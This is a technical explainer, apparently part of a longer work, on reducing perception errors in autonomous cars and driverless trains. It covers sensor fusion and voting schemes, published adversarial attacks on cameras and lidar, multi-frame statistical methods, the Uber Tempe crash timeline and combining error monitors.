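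Voting also requires a yes-or-no question. Three systems can vote on whether to brake, but if each draws the lane in a slightly different place, there may be no majority. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, propose the Primary-Guardian-Fallback scheme for such decisions. The primary system estimates the lane's position, and the guardian checks whether that estimate is valid. If the guardian finds it valid, the car uses it. Otherwise, the car uses the fallback system's estimate.

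Suppose each system is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The final answer is then wrong in three cases:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian approves its answer, with probability p².
- The primary is right, the guardian rejects its answer and the fallback is wrong, with probability p²(1 − p).
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects its answer and the fallback is wrong too, also with probability p²(1 − p).

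These add up to 3p² − 2p³, the error rate of a majority vote among three systems. For a yes-or-no question, the two schemes are identical. In Mobileye's example, the camera is the primary, the radar is the guardian and the lidar is the fallback. If the camera and the radar disagree about braking, the lidar's answer must match one of theirs, and the car follows that majority.

The scheme resolves disagreements, but it still assumes that its subsystems fail independently. If a primary and its guardian make the same error, the guardian accepts the wrong answer and the car never uses the fallback.

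### The case against one large network

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz also argue that a developer shouldn't simply feed all the sensors into one network. Their example is an artificial problem whose correct answer is +1 or −1. Two inputs, representing radar and lidar, each equal the correct answer except with a small probability ε. The third source, representing the camera, is just as accurate, but the network has to multiply three numbers to get the camera's answer.

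If each source has its own network and the three vote, the error rate falls to the order of ε². A single network trained on all three sources learns the two easy ones first. It then classifies so many training examples correctly that few are left to teach it to use the camera, the difficult one. According to their theorem, its error stays at about ε for 1/ε times as long as it would take to learn from the camera alone. With ε = 0.001, training would have to run a thousand times longer to reduce the error rate from one in 1,000 towards a few in a million.

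The theorem describes a delay in only one invented problem, so it doesn't establish a limit on all feature fusion. A developer might shorten the delay by training each sensor's layers separately before combining them, or by switching off the sensors that are easiest to learn from in some of the training examples. Mobileye also sells the approach that the argument supports.

### Obstacle detection for driverless trains

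Railway engineers have used similar reasoning to ask whether a regulator could approve a freight train with no staff on board. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) extends earlier work on this question by Peleska, Haxthausen and Lecomte. The design uses conventional, certifiable software for most of the train's control system and neural networks only for detecting obstacles.

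Peleska and colleagues aim for obstacle detection that meets safety integrity level 3 (SIL-3), the second highest of four levels in railway standards, with fewer than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). Their design has three modules with two channels each. The train treats the track as clear only if all three modules agree that it is. Otherwise it takes the safe action, so one module reporting an obstacle is enough to slow the train.

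As an illustration with invented numbers, if each of the three modules misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the misses are independent, all three miss only one obstacle in a billion. If each module also raises a false alarm on 1% of clear stretches, and any one alarm slows the train, the train slows needlessly on about 3% of those stretches. A railway can tolerate these slowdowns better than a motorway, because its signalling system keeps other trains off the occupied track.

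Peleska and colleagues conclude that the design can meet the target for trains travelling at up to 120 km/h, even with cameras as the only sensors. They set the speed limit because nobody has published reliable failure rates for camera-based detection on faster trains. They consider convincing safety assurance for driverless high-speed passenger trains infeasible at present.

The calculation assumes that the channels are stochastically independent, which is least plausible when they all use cameras. Fog or a low sun could affect all six. The target rate allows at most one dangerous failure from such a shared cause in 10 million hours. Peleska and colleagues suggest adding radar, lidar or infrared sensors to reduce the failure rate further. Their mathematical model also leaves some failure probabilities unspecified, so engineers can insert measured values when they have them.

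### Fog, darkness and training data

Darkness is the condition that best supports treating the sensors' errors as independent, because cameras need light from the scene, whereas radar and lidar emit their own signals. If a camera misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night, while a lidar misses 1% at any time, their misses are still independent overall, because nightfall makes pedestrians harder to detect only for the camera.

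Fog can affect both cameras and lidar, so the same scenes are hard for both. If each sensor misses 1% of pedestrians in clear air and 20% in fog, and 5% of driving takes place in fog, both miss the same pedestrian more than five times as often as they would if their misses were independent.

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors acknowledge that fog, heavy rain and snow disturb both the camera and the lidar. They argue that the two sensors make different kinds of errors, because the camera misses objects while the lidar reports phantom ones when its pulses bounce off particles in the air. They expect the phantom obstacles to make the car drive slowly, so even a needless emergency stop would not be dangerous.

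A majority vote among the camera, radar and lidar is only a partial safeguard in fog. Fog weakens the lidar pulses that travel to a distant person and back, so the lidar can miss real objects as well as report false ones. If the camera and lidar both miss a pedestrian, the vote overrules the radar, which may be the only sensor still working properly. A car that slowed down whenever the radar alone reported an obstacle would be safer in fog, but it would also slow down for irrelevant metal objects.

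Systems that use different sensors can still fail together if their training data has the same gaps. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz describe an automatic labelling system that saves a great deal of human work by using an expensive lidar and large networks to produce training labels for Mobileye's products. A large "teacher" network then trains smaller ones for different chips. But if the camera system and the radar and lidar system were trained on labels that left out people in wheelchairs, both might miss a person in a wheelchair.

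Using different sensors can help even with objects that no network has learned to recognize. A lidar detects a solid object in the lane whether or not the software can classify it, but this helps only if the software responds to unclassified obstacles instead of discarding them.

Mobileye also tries to use methods that make different errors within its camera system. It describes one method that detects vehicles by appearance and another that triangulates their position from several cameras. Mud on one lens may then affect only part of the system, although darkness affects both methods.

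### Gains from fusion and losses when a sensor fails

Adding a second type of sensor usually improves accuracy on ordinary test data, but sometimes only slightly. In *TransFusion* (2022), Bai and colleagues tested a lidar detector on nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. Adding cameras raised mean average precision (the average over all object classes) from 65.5% to 68.9%, a far smaller improvement than multiplying the two sensors' error rates would suggest.

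In *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (2025), Paek and Kong combined a camera, a lidar and a radar that also measures height. They report an average precision of 73.6% for three-dimensional detection on K-Radar, a dataset that includes fog, rain and snow. This is an improvement of 20.1% over earlier fusion methods, but it doesn't show how much the additional sensors contributed, because the comparison is between ways of combining sensors.

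A network trained only with two sensors can perform badly with one. In *UniBEV* (2023), Wang and colleagues tested fusion networks on nuScenes with both sensors, with lidar alone and with cameras alone. The table gives each network's mean average precision, averaged over the three cases.

| Network | Average over the three cases |
|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 43.5% |
| MetaBEV | 48.7% |
| UniBEV | 52.5% |

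BEVFusion joins the features from the two sensors directly. UniBEV arranges both sensors' features in the same way, so its later layers can use either set alone. A test in which every sensor works would not reveal the nine-point gap between the two methods.

A missing sensor is easier to handle than a dirty or misaligned one, because the software can detect that no data are arriving. A dirty or misaligned sensor keeps sending data that may look normal. Dong and colleagues tested detectors with 27 kinds of corruption in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (2023). Fusion models were more robust than single-sensor models, and camera-only models were extremely vulnerable to corrupted images. Corruptions that simulated motion reduced performance the most in all the models.

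These benchmarks count all objects equally, a practice that Ceccarelli and Montecchi criticise, so a ten-point drop could come from errors on distant parked cars or on pedestrians just in front of the car.

### Giving a failing sensor less weight

A system can reduce the influence of a sensor that seems unreliable. Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, trained a separate monitor for each sensor to predict from that sensor's input whether detection would succeed. The fusion network then weighted each sensor by its predicted probability of success. This improved a leading multimodal detector by 4.6%.

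As a simplified example, suppose a dazzled camera gives a pedestrian a probability of 0.1 and the lidar gives 0.9. With equal weights, the average is 0.5. If the monitors predict a 0.2 probability of success for the camera and 0.8 for the lidar, weighting by these values gives 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.74.

The method works only if the monitor detects the problem. Kuhn's monitors are trained on earlier mistakes, so they may not detect a new kind of failure. A monitor that misclassifies an unusual scene as a sensor fault can also reduce the weight given to the only sensor that has detected a hazard.

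In *Resilient Sensor Fusion Under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025), Park and colleagues describe a network with one decoder for camera features, one for lidar features and one for both. A router picks a decoder separately for each possible object, based on the quality of the features at that location. If something blocks only the left camera, the network can rely on lidar on the left and still use both sensors on the right. The network did better than earlier ones in tests with failed sensors and extreme weather, but the router is also a network and can make mistakes.

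Combining several sources of information can also improve predictions of when the whole driving system will fail. Kuhn used recordings of earlier failures to predict when a human driver would have to take over. Predictions were 78.8% accurate using the car's speed, steering and similar data, 79.6% using its planned path and 85.1% using camera images. Combining the three predictions raised accuracy to 89.1%. The combined monitor predicted more than 86% of failures seven seconds ahead, with a false positive rate just under 15%. At that rate, a monitor that made a separate judgment every few seconds would often interrupt a normal drive with false alarms.

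### Are cameras enough?

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and relies on cameras for its driver-assistance software. Waymo, which operates driverless robotaxis, uses 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars in its sixth-generation system. The two companies disagree partly about cost and partly about whether extra sensors make a car safer.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued in August 2025 that lidar and radar reduce safety because it is unclear which sensor is right when their readings conflict with the cameras'. Supporters of the camera-only approach also point out that people drive by sight and that road signs and markings are designed for human eyes. Cameras are cheap enough to install in every car, which gives the manufacturer more driving data for training.

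Contradictory sensors are a real problem. In the example with sensors A and B, letting either one trigger hard braking was slightly worse than using the better sensor alone. But without B, the car can't use disagreement between the sensors as a warning, which is how the graded response lowered the cost from 299 to 45. Musk's argument is therefore strongest against a car that handles conflicts poorly or has a second sensor that raises many false alarms.

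The comparison with human sight doesn't settle the matter either, because a camera is not equivalent to a human eye and brain. People also crash in fog, at night and when the sun blinds them, and a self-driving car may have to be safer than they are.

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz consider lidar-centred systems such as Waymo's reliable but expensive, and camera-only systems such as Tesla's cheap but harder to make reliable. They place Mobileye between the two. They cite a public tracker of Tesla's software as evidence that more data brings only gradual progress. The tracker is not a controlled test, and Mobileye has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

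Comparing Waymo's and Tesla's safety records can't isolate the effect of the sensors, because Waymo's robotaxis drive in selected areas with detailed maps, while Tesla's customers supervise their cars on all kinds of road. A fair experiment would run the same software on the same roads with and without lidar. Extra sensors also don't solve every problem. Weißenberg (2026) points out in *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion* that neither camera-only cars nor cars that combine sensors reliably recognise unusual scenarios.

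The clearest official test of the camera-only approach is NHTSA's investigation of whether Tesla's software detects poor visibility and warns the driver in time. It began in October 2024 after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. The investigation is now at the engineering analysis stage, which can precede a recall. In July 2026 the agency was still gathering data and had not decided whether the cars have a safety defect.

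A finding against Tesla wouldn't prove that every car needs lidar, since better detection of poor visibility might be enough for a car with an attentive driver. A driverless car would have to stop or rely on another sensor, because there is no driver to warn.

### Deceiving one sensor or all of them

An attacker who deceives one sensor may deceive the fused system too. In *Fusion Is Not Enough* (2024), Cheng and colleagues attacked networks that combine cameras and lidar by altering only what the cameras recorded. In one test, mean average precision fell from 0.824 to 0.353. Feature fusion allowed the false camera data to outweigh the lidar's correct measurements of distance and shape.

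Separate detectors with a suitable decision rule could limit such an attack. If the car slows when either sensor detects an obstacle, an attacker can't hide a person by fooling only the camera. This rule also makes false alarms easier to cause, because the attacker has to create a phantom obstacle in only one sensor. Requiring both sensors to agree makes false alarms harder to cause, but lets an attacker hide a person by fooling just one sensor.

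An attacker can also target the camera and lidar at once. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao and colleagues designed physical objects that detectors combining camera and lidar data missed. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across several kinds of object and fusion method, and it caused a driving system to crash in every simulated run. An object's shape affects both the camera image and the lidar echoes, so an attacker doesn't need separate access to each sensor.

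A study from the 2026 NDSS security symposium found similar weaknesses in thermal cameras. It tested three cameras, three detectors and two models that fuse thermal and ordinary images. Parker (2026) reports in *Not a Software Bug or Hack* that heat sources reduced average precision for pedestrians by up to 50% with thermal images alone and up to 45% with fusion. Adding ordinary images therefore offered little protection in the worst cases.

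In some tests at up to 40 km/h, the systems missed every pedestrian. Heat sources also created false obstacles in up to 91% of attempts, and some false images remained for minutes after the source was gone. These are the highest values from particular tests, so they don't show how often a car would fail. The researchers developed signal processing that detects and suppresses some of the false patterns.

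Hot machinery or a sudden change in temperature can cause similar errors without an attacker. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a comparable weakness in stereo cameras. The software calculates the distance to a point by finding that point in two images. A repeated pattern, such as the stripes of a fence, offers several plausible matches, and choosing the wrong one gives a wrong distance.

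Sara Rampazzi's team at the university found the problem across several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In one driving test, a pattern projected onto the back of a vehicle made part of it appear enough closer than it was to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Switching to another stereo algorithm would not remove this common cause of failure, but lidar and radar measure distance without matching two images.

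The researchers also developed defences that address the cause. For conventional algorithms, they wrote software that recognises repeated patterns and prevents the system from choosing a wrong match. They modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns. They tested the defences in simulation and on a real vehicle, and are due to present the study in November 2026 at ACM CCS, a computer security conference.

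## Gathering evidence over several images

A system can also catch some of a camera's errors by using more than one image of the same object. A pedestrian who looks like a plastic bag in one image may look like a person in the next, after taking a step or coming out of a shadow. The benefit depends on how much the images differ and on how long the system can wait for them.

### What a second image adds

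Successive video frames, taken a fraction of a second apart, give the system new information about the scene. The noise in the picture changes, and an object may turn or move clear of a parked car. Views from different positions, taken by two cameras or by one camera on a moving car, also add information because they can reveal a side of the object that was hidden.

Test-time augmentation uses only one image. The software makes altered copies, such as mirrored, cropped or shifted versions, runs the classifier on each and averages the results. This can correct errors caused by quirks of the network, such as a label that changes when the object moves a few pixels to the left. But if glare has wiped out a pedestrian's outline in the original image, the outline is missing from every copy too. Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Failing to Learn*, count a detector with test-time augmentation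 as a better single-image detector, because it still doesn't use time or position.

### Counting detections

The simplest way to combine frames is an M-of-N rule, which raises an alarm when the detector reports an object in at least M of the last N frames. If each frame produces a detection with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of an alarm is

P(alarm) = the sum, for k from M to N, of C(N, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

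where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of N. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian in 80% of the frames that contain one and in 5% of the frames that don't.

| Rule | Pedestrians detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Single frame | 80% | 5% |
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 22.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 0.00003% |

The 2-of-5 and 3-of-5 rules reduce both misses and false alarms, which no change of threshold on a single frame could do.

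An M-of-N rule ignores the confidence of each detection. A system can instead average the classifier's probabilities over the frames, which counts weak detections and reduces the effect of a single odd frame. However, an average cannot exceed its highest value, so a long series of weak detections still gives a low average.

### Multiplying the odds

Bayesian updating lets weak hints add up. After n independent frames,

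odds = prior odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Each L is a likelihood ratio, the probability of that frame's result if the object is a pedestrian divided by the probability of the same result if the object is a bag. If a detector reports "pedestrian" for 75% of pedestrians and 25% of bags, each "pedestrian" report has a likelihood ratio of 3 and each "bag" report has a likelihood ratio of 1/3.

Suppose the odds of a pedestrian are 1 to 100 before the first frame, about the same as in the bag example, and every frame produces a "pedestrian" report.

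| Frames | Odds of a pedestrian | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 100 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 3 to 100 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 2.4 to 1 | 71% |
| 8 | 66 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 9 | 197 to 1 | 99.5% |

It takes nine frames to reach a probability of 99%. If the system calculated a probability from each frame separately and averaged the nine results, the average would still be 2.9%.

A real pedestrian would seldom produce nine such reports in a row, because this detector misclassifies pedestrians a quarter of the time. Each "bag" report cancels one "pedestrian" report, so reaching 99% would take about 18 frames on average. But the car doesn't need to reach 99% before it acts. With the penalties from the bag example, slowing down is already the best action when the probability of a pedestrian is 1%, and hard braking becomes the best action once "pedestrian" reports outnumber "bag" reports by five.

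### When to stop collecting

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out in the 1940s how to decide when the evidence is sufficient. His sequential probability ratio test multiplies the likelihood ratios frame by frame and stops when the product reaches an upper or a lower limit. If α is the acceptable rate of false alarms and β the acceptable rate of misses, the limits are approximately

upper limit = (1 − β) / α

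lower limit = β / (1 − α)

For α = 1% and β = 0.1%, the limits are about 100 and 0.001. The detector above reaches the upper limit when "pedestrian" reports outnumber "bag" reports by five, and the lower limit when "bag" reports outnumber "pedestrian" reports by seven. This takes about 10 frames on average for a pedestrian and 14 for a bag. The test requires more evidence for "bag" because it allows fewer misses than false alarms.

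The test needs fewer frames for clear cases than for unclear ones, whereas a 3-of-5 rule always uses five. If the frames are independent, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer frames on average. But the test has no time limit, so an ambiguous object could keep it running until the car reaches it. A developer therefore has to set a time after which the car acts on whatever evidence it has.

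### Thirty frames can be worth one

All these figures depend on the frames being independent given the true class. Frames from one second of video share the same lighting, background and camera, so a single condition can cause errors in all of them (a common-cause failure).

Suppose the detector's miss rate per frame is still 20%, but it misses the same one in five pedestrians in every frame and always detects the others. Every M-of-N rule in the table then detects exactly 80% of pedestrians, so the extra frames don't improve detection.

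Most real cases lie in between. Let r be the correlation between the scores of any two frames of the same object, measured across objects of one class. If each score has variance σ², the average of n scores has variance σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. An average of independent scores would have the same variance if their number were

effective number of frames = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation r | Effective number for 30 frames |
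|---|---|
| 0 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/r, so with a correlation of 0.9 even a thousand frames are worth only 1.1.

Ignoring the correlation can make a system far too confident. Thirty "pedestrian" reports, treated as independent, multiply the odds by 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion. With a correlation of 0.9, the effective number of reports is only about 1.1, so a better estimate of the factor is 3¹·¹, or about 3.4. This raises the probability from 1% to about 3%, rather than to near certainty. This use of the effective number is exact only for normally distributed scores with equal correlations, but ignoring the correlation would cause an error of similar size with other scores.

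The correlation usually falls as the images become more different. Two images with a correlation of 0.2 provide as much evidence as 1.7 independent ones, which is more than the 30 near-copies provide. A developer may therefore gain more from a few images taken at different distances and angles than from processing every frame.

A wildlife camera can wait a minute for an animal to turn its head, but waiting even one second for a better view of a pedestrian may leave a car too little distance to stop. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 14 metres in that second, roughly the distance it needs to stop when it brakes at 7 metres per second squared.

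### Disagreement between frames as a warning

If a detector finds a car in one frame and nothing in the next, the car has probably not vanished. Ramanagopal and colleagues used such inconsistencies to find objects that a detector had missed. They compared images in two ways:

- Over time, a tracker follows a patch of the image from frame to frame. If the tracker still has an object where the detector reports nothing, the system flags a possible miss.
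- Between two cameras, the software uses the measured shift between the images to transfer each detection from one picture to the other. A detection with no counterpart is also a possible miss.

Some of these flags are false, because trackers drift and one camera may see an object that the other can't. A second classifier therefore predicts whether each flag is correct, using features such as its position, size and overlap with other detections. The researchers trained the system only on images from a video game, then tested it on KITTI, a public collection of real driving recordings.

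The table gives F1, here for detecting cars, before and after the system added the missed cars it had found.

| Detector | F1 alone | F1 with recovered cars |
|---|---|---|
| SSD | 69.6% | 73.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 80.2% | 81.0% |
| RRC | 84.0% | 87.5% |

The gains are modest, and they might be smaller for detectors trained on real images, which would miss fewer cars to begin with. The flags were quite reliable. For RRC, the comparison over time found missed cars with an average precision of 0.87 if the system accepted every flag, and 0.94 with the second classifier. For SSD, the second classifier raised average precision from 0.65 to 0.87. This classifier needed only about 5 milliseconds per frame, so the check could run while the car drives.

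Comparing images over time and comparing them between cameras caught largely different errors. With RRC, the comparison over time flagged 1,335 misses in the KITTI recordings and the comparison between cameras flagged 1,509, but the two had only 493 in common. This is a reason to use both checks in a car with two cameras.

An inconsistency can appear only if the detector gets at least one image right, so comparing images cannot reveal an object that it misses in every frame and from both cameras. Ramanagopal and colleagues also point out that a late detection may be useless. If a car pulls out of a driveway and the detector first finds it ten frames later, a crash may already have happened.

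In their Oxford results, some junctions produced about twice as many flagged misses per frame as others that looked similar, which suggests that such persistent errors are not rare accidents. If something about a place makes cars hard to detect, every frame recorded there shares the problem. A developer can use a map of these places to decide where to test and which images to label. The experiment covered only missed cars, so it provides no figures for misclassifications, such as a detected pedestrian labelled as a bag.

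*Weighted Average Precision* (2020) proposes measuring how much the detections in two video frames differ to recognise attacks on a car's detector. It also reports that tracking makes an attack harder, but that a carefully designed one can still succeed.

### The changing labels in Tempe

In the 2018 Tempe crash, Uber's software had more than five seconds of measurements to combine. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The first label came from radar, and all the later ones came from lidar.

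| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
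| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software erased her tracking history each time it changed her label, and it predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, so it never predicted that she would cross the road.

The system recognised an emergency 4.4 seconds after the first detection. The car had travelled about 87 metres in that time and was about 23 metres from the point of impact. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and the braking force could build up only gradually. The car needed about 40 metres to stop within those limits.

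A majority vote over the labels would not have corrected the error, because the timeline contained only "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", never "pedestrian". Her positions were more useful than the labels, because a person walking at a normal pace covers nearly two metres between the first lidar detection and 3.9 seconds before impact. That is enough to distinguish someone crossing a road from an object that stands still or follows a lane.

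More camera images would not have helped much in the early seconds either, because she became visible in the recording from the car's forward camera only about two seconds before impact. NTSB investigators found that people at the site could see considerably better than the video from a separate monitoring camera suggests, so her late appearance in the recording was due to the cameras rather than the street lighting.

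After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, and to allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. In the company's simulation of the crash, the newer software labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, when she was about 88 metres away. It began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her. But Uber ran the simulation itself, and because the new version also labelled her correctly, it is unclear how much the saved positions contributed.

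The unstable label could also have served as a warning. If the car had started to brake 2.7 seconds before impact, after the label had switched several times, it would have had about 54 metres to stop and needed about 42. Whether it is practical to brake when a label keeps switching depends on how often this happens with harmless objects, since the car would slow down for them too.

### Does motion defeat an altered sign?

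An approaching car records a traffic sign from many distances and angles. In 2017 this led to a dispute about whether an attacker could alter a sign so that a car would misread it throughout the approach.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that motion largely removes the danger. They altered images of stop signs to deceive a detector, printed them at a small size and photographed the prints from two distances. At 0.5 metres, the detector found 65% of the ordinary signs but only 29% of those with the most effective alteration. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the ordinary signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the alteration made almost no difference.

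They also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it. On one approach, the detector labelled an altered sign a sports ball in two frames and got it right in all the others. Lu and colleagues concluded that a rolling majority vote over the frames would be enough to identify the sign.

The photographs support this conclusion less well than the drive does. At 1.5 metres the detector missed 72% of the ordinary signs, so a majority vote over such images would usually have missed them too. The experimenters also used alterations designed for a single fixed image. They left open whether an attacker could design an alteration that works from most viewpoints, and said that if not, altered signs might be only a curiosity.

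Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that an object can be designed to deceive an image classifier over a wide range of viewpoints and lighting. They made two such objects with a 3D printer and photographed each one 100 times.

| Object | Intended wrong label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82 (rifle) | 16 | 2 |
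| Baseball | 59 (espresso) | 31 | 10 |

A majority vote over the turtle photographs would have returned "rifle". With an object like this, more images make the system more confident in the wrong answer. However, the test used a classifier on still photographs, not a detector in a moving car.

Eykholt and colleagues attacked detectors directly by putting stickers on stop signs. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) cites a success rate of 63.5% for that attack and reports 60.5% in its own reproduction. At such a rate, a majority vote over the frames would often miss the sign.

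Lu, Sibai and Fabry soon revised their own view in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017). The paper describes physical objects that deceive two standard detectors. It also describes alterations that work across whole image sequences, although these had to be large. An attacker who has prepared for motion can therefore still succeed, even though motion defeats an alteration made for one view.

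### Memory in commercial sign recognition

Wang and colleagues then tested attacks on four cars from leading US brands, from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs using three published methods, including the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues. Two of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack worked on all three attempts, both against the same car's stop-sign detection. The other 28 never worked. The success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when the attackers tried their methods on unfamiliar research models.

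The experimenters suspected that the cars' memory was partly responsible. To test this, they showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and drove past the empty spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking keeps an object for about three seconds at most, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its position.

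A car that stores a sign after one detection follows a 1-of-N rule in which N covers the whole approach. Suppose an attack works with probability x at each of m independent opportunities to detect the sign. Then

P(real sign stays hidden) = xᵐ

P(fake sign appears) = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time but makes a fake one appear 97% of the time. A researcher who ignored the system's memory and averaged over the frames would conclude that both attacks succeed 50% of the time.

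Wang and colleagues applied a version of this calculation to success rates they had measured at different distances. Even with full access to the detector, a sticker attack that hid the sign in 56.8% of frames had only a 6.6% chance of hiding it for the whole approach. The attack worked almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where a single detection is enough to defeat it. For the most effective of the three attacks, the success rate fell from 87.1% of frames to 45.1% for the whole approach. Its designers also made a version for fake signs, which had a calculated success rate of 64.2% against unfamiliar detectors, compared with 12.4% for hiding a sign.

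The formulas apply when an attack's success at one moment is independent of its success at the next. In practice, a sticker that has just worked is likely to keep working in the same light. This correlation makes the probability of hiding a sign higher than xᵐ and the probability of faking one lower than 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ. If the attack either worked for the entire approach or failed for all of it, both probabilities would be x.

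The results from the cars don't clearly confirm the explanation either. Attacks deceived only one car, which had the memory, while the car without it resisted every attack. Differences between the cars' detectors must therefore matter too, and in this small sample they may matter more. The cars also drove at only 5 mph, which gave them over 20 seconds to detect a sign from 50 metres, compared with less than four at 30 mph. Wang and colleagues didn't try fake signs on the cars, so the claim that memory makes fake-sign attacks easier comes from the calculation.

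### How memory preserves an error

Memory is useful when the camera can no longer see an object that is still there. If a lorry blocks the view of a stop sign just before the junction, or low sun dazzles the camera, a car that has already stored the sign can still stop. However, a car that has stored a sign by mistake also keeps acting on it, even after the camera has a clear view of an empty roadside.

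How long the system should keep a detection depends on the object. A stop sign will be in the same place a minute later, but a pedestrian may have left the lane or entered it. For anything that moves, the system has to store direction and speed as well as position, and lower its confidence in the position over time.

How the system replaces an old label with a new one also matters. If the stored label never changes, the car relies on its earliest detection, made from the greatest distance and with the fewest pixels. If each new label replaces the last, one misclassified frame can override many correct ones. Wang and colleagues note that whether an attack that makes the system mistake one sign for another succeeds would depend on this choice. Requiring several detections before storing or replacing a label protects against single errors at either step, but it takes more time.

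Bayesian updating never makes a final choice, because new evidence can always shift the odds. However, a system that treats correlated frames as independent becomes very slow to change its answer. Suppose a half-hidden pedestrian produces 30 "bag" reports in one second, and the software multiplies the odds of a pedestrian by 1/3 each time. When the person steps into view, it takes 28 "pedestrian" reports to raise the probability enough for the car to slow down. At 30 frames a second, that is almost a second, or 13 metres at 50 km/h. If the developer had stopped the odds from falling below 1 to 10,000, three reports would have been enough.

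## Combining the measures and acting on a rejection

When a half-hidden pedestrian steps into view, a car can have evidence beyond the camera's frames. Lidar may already have detected a solid object, other networks may have assigned different labels, and an input check may have flagged the image as unusual. A layered system combines this evidence to choose an action. Its safety depends on how often the measures miss the same errors and on what the car does when the system withholds a label.

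### One chain from image to action

A car could combine the measures in five stages:

1. An input check compares each camera image with the training data and tests it for glare, blur and low contrast.
2. The camera, radar and lidar each have their own detector, and several networks label the camera image.
3. A tracker links the detections into objects and accumulates evidence about each object over successive frames.
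4. A decision rule compares the expected costs of the possible actions and withholds the label if acting on it would be too risky.
5. After a rejection, the car uses a fallback, such as slowing down.

| Stage | Errors it can catch | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | Degraded images, unknown objects that look unlike the training data | An ordinary-looking pedestrian labelled as a bag |
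| Several sensors and networks | Confusion between known classes, conditions that degrade one sensor, deception of one sensor | Errors that the sensors or networks share |
| Evidence over time | Brief confusion or glare, deception that works from only one angle | Errors that last for the whole approach |
| Reject option | Confusion between classes with similar probabilities, unknown objects if there is a "neither" class | Confident errors |
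| Fallback | None, but it limits the harm from errors caught earlier | Every error that the earlier stages accepted |

No stage reliably stops an adaptive attacker, who can design an object to pass all of them.

The input check should pass on its warning instead of discarding the image. In light fog, the reconstruction error may exceed the threshold even though the camera's detector still recognises a person. If the car discards the image, it loses that detection. Instead, the car can give less weight to the camera's "bag" labels and still respond to any report of a pedestrian.

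Suppose the camera networks give an object at dusk a pedestrian probability of 0.0005. With the losses from the bag example, the car would continue. The input check detects low contrast, so the probability may be wrong. The lidar then measures a solid object moving towards the lane, a reading 20 times as likely for a pedestrian as for a bag. This raises the probability to about 0.01, and the car slows down. A few frames later the object is closer, the networks classify it as a pedestrian, and the car brakes hard.

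### What two monitors catch together

Suppose a classifier assigns 1,000,000 labels and 1,000 are wrong. Monitor A catches 60% of the errors, monitor B catches 50%, and the system rejects a label if either monitor flags it. The number of errors that remain depends on how many of the same errors both monitors catch.

| Overlap | Errors caught | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| B catches only errors that A also catches | 600 | 400 |
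| The catches are independent | 800 | 200 |
| B catches every error that A misses | 1,000 | 0 |

The two catch rates are the same in every row, so the developer has to count the errors that both monitors miss. At one error per 1,000 decisions, collecting just 100 errors takes about 100,000 labelled decisions.

False rejections add up too. If each monitor wrongly rejects 1% of the 999,000 correct labels, independently of the other, the system loses 1.99% of them, or about 19,900. Only about 4% of all rejections are then of wrong labels. If both monitors wrongly reject the same labels, the system loses 9,990.

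The system could instead reject a label only when both monitors flag it. If the monitors are independent, this would reject only about 100 correct labels, but it would leave 700 errors.

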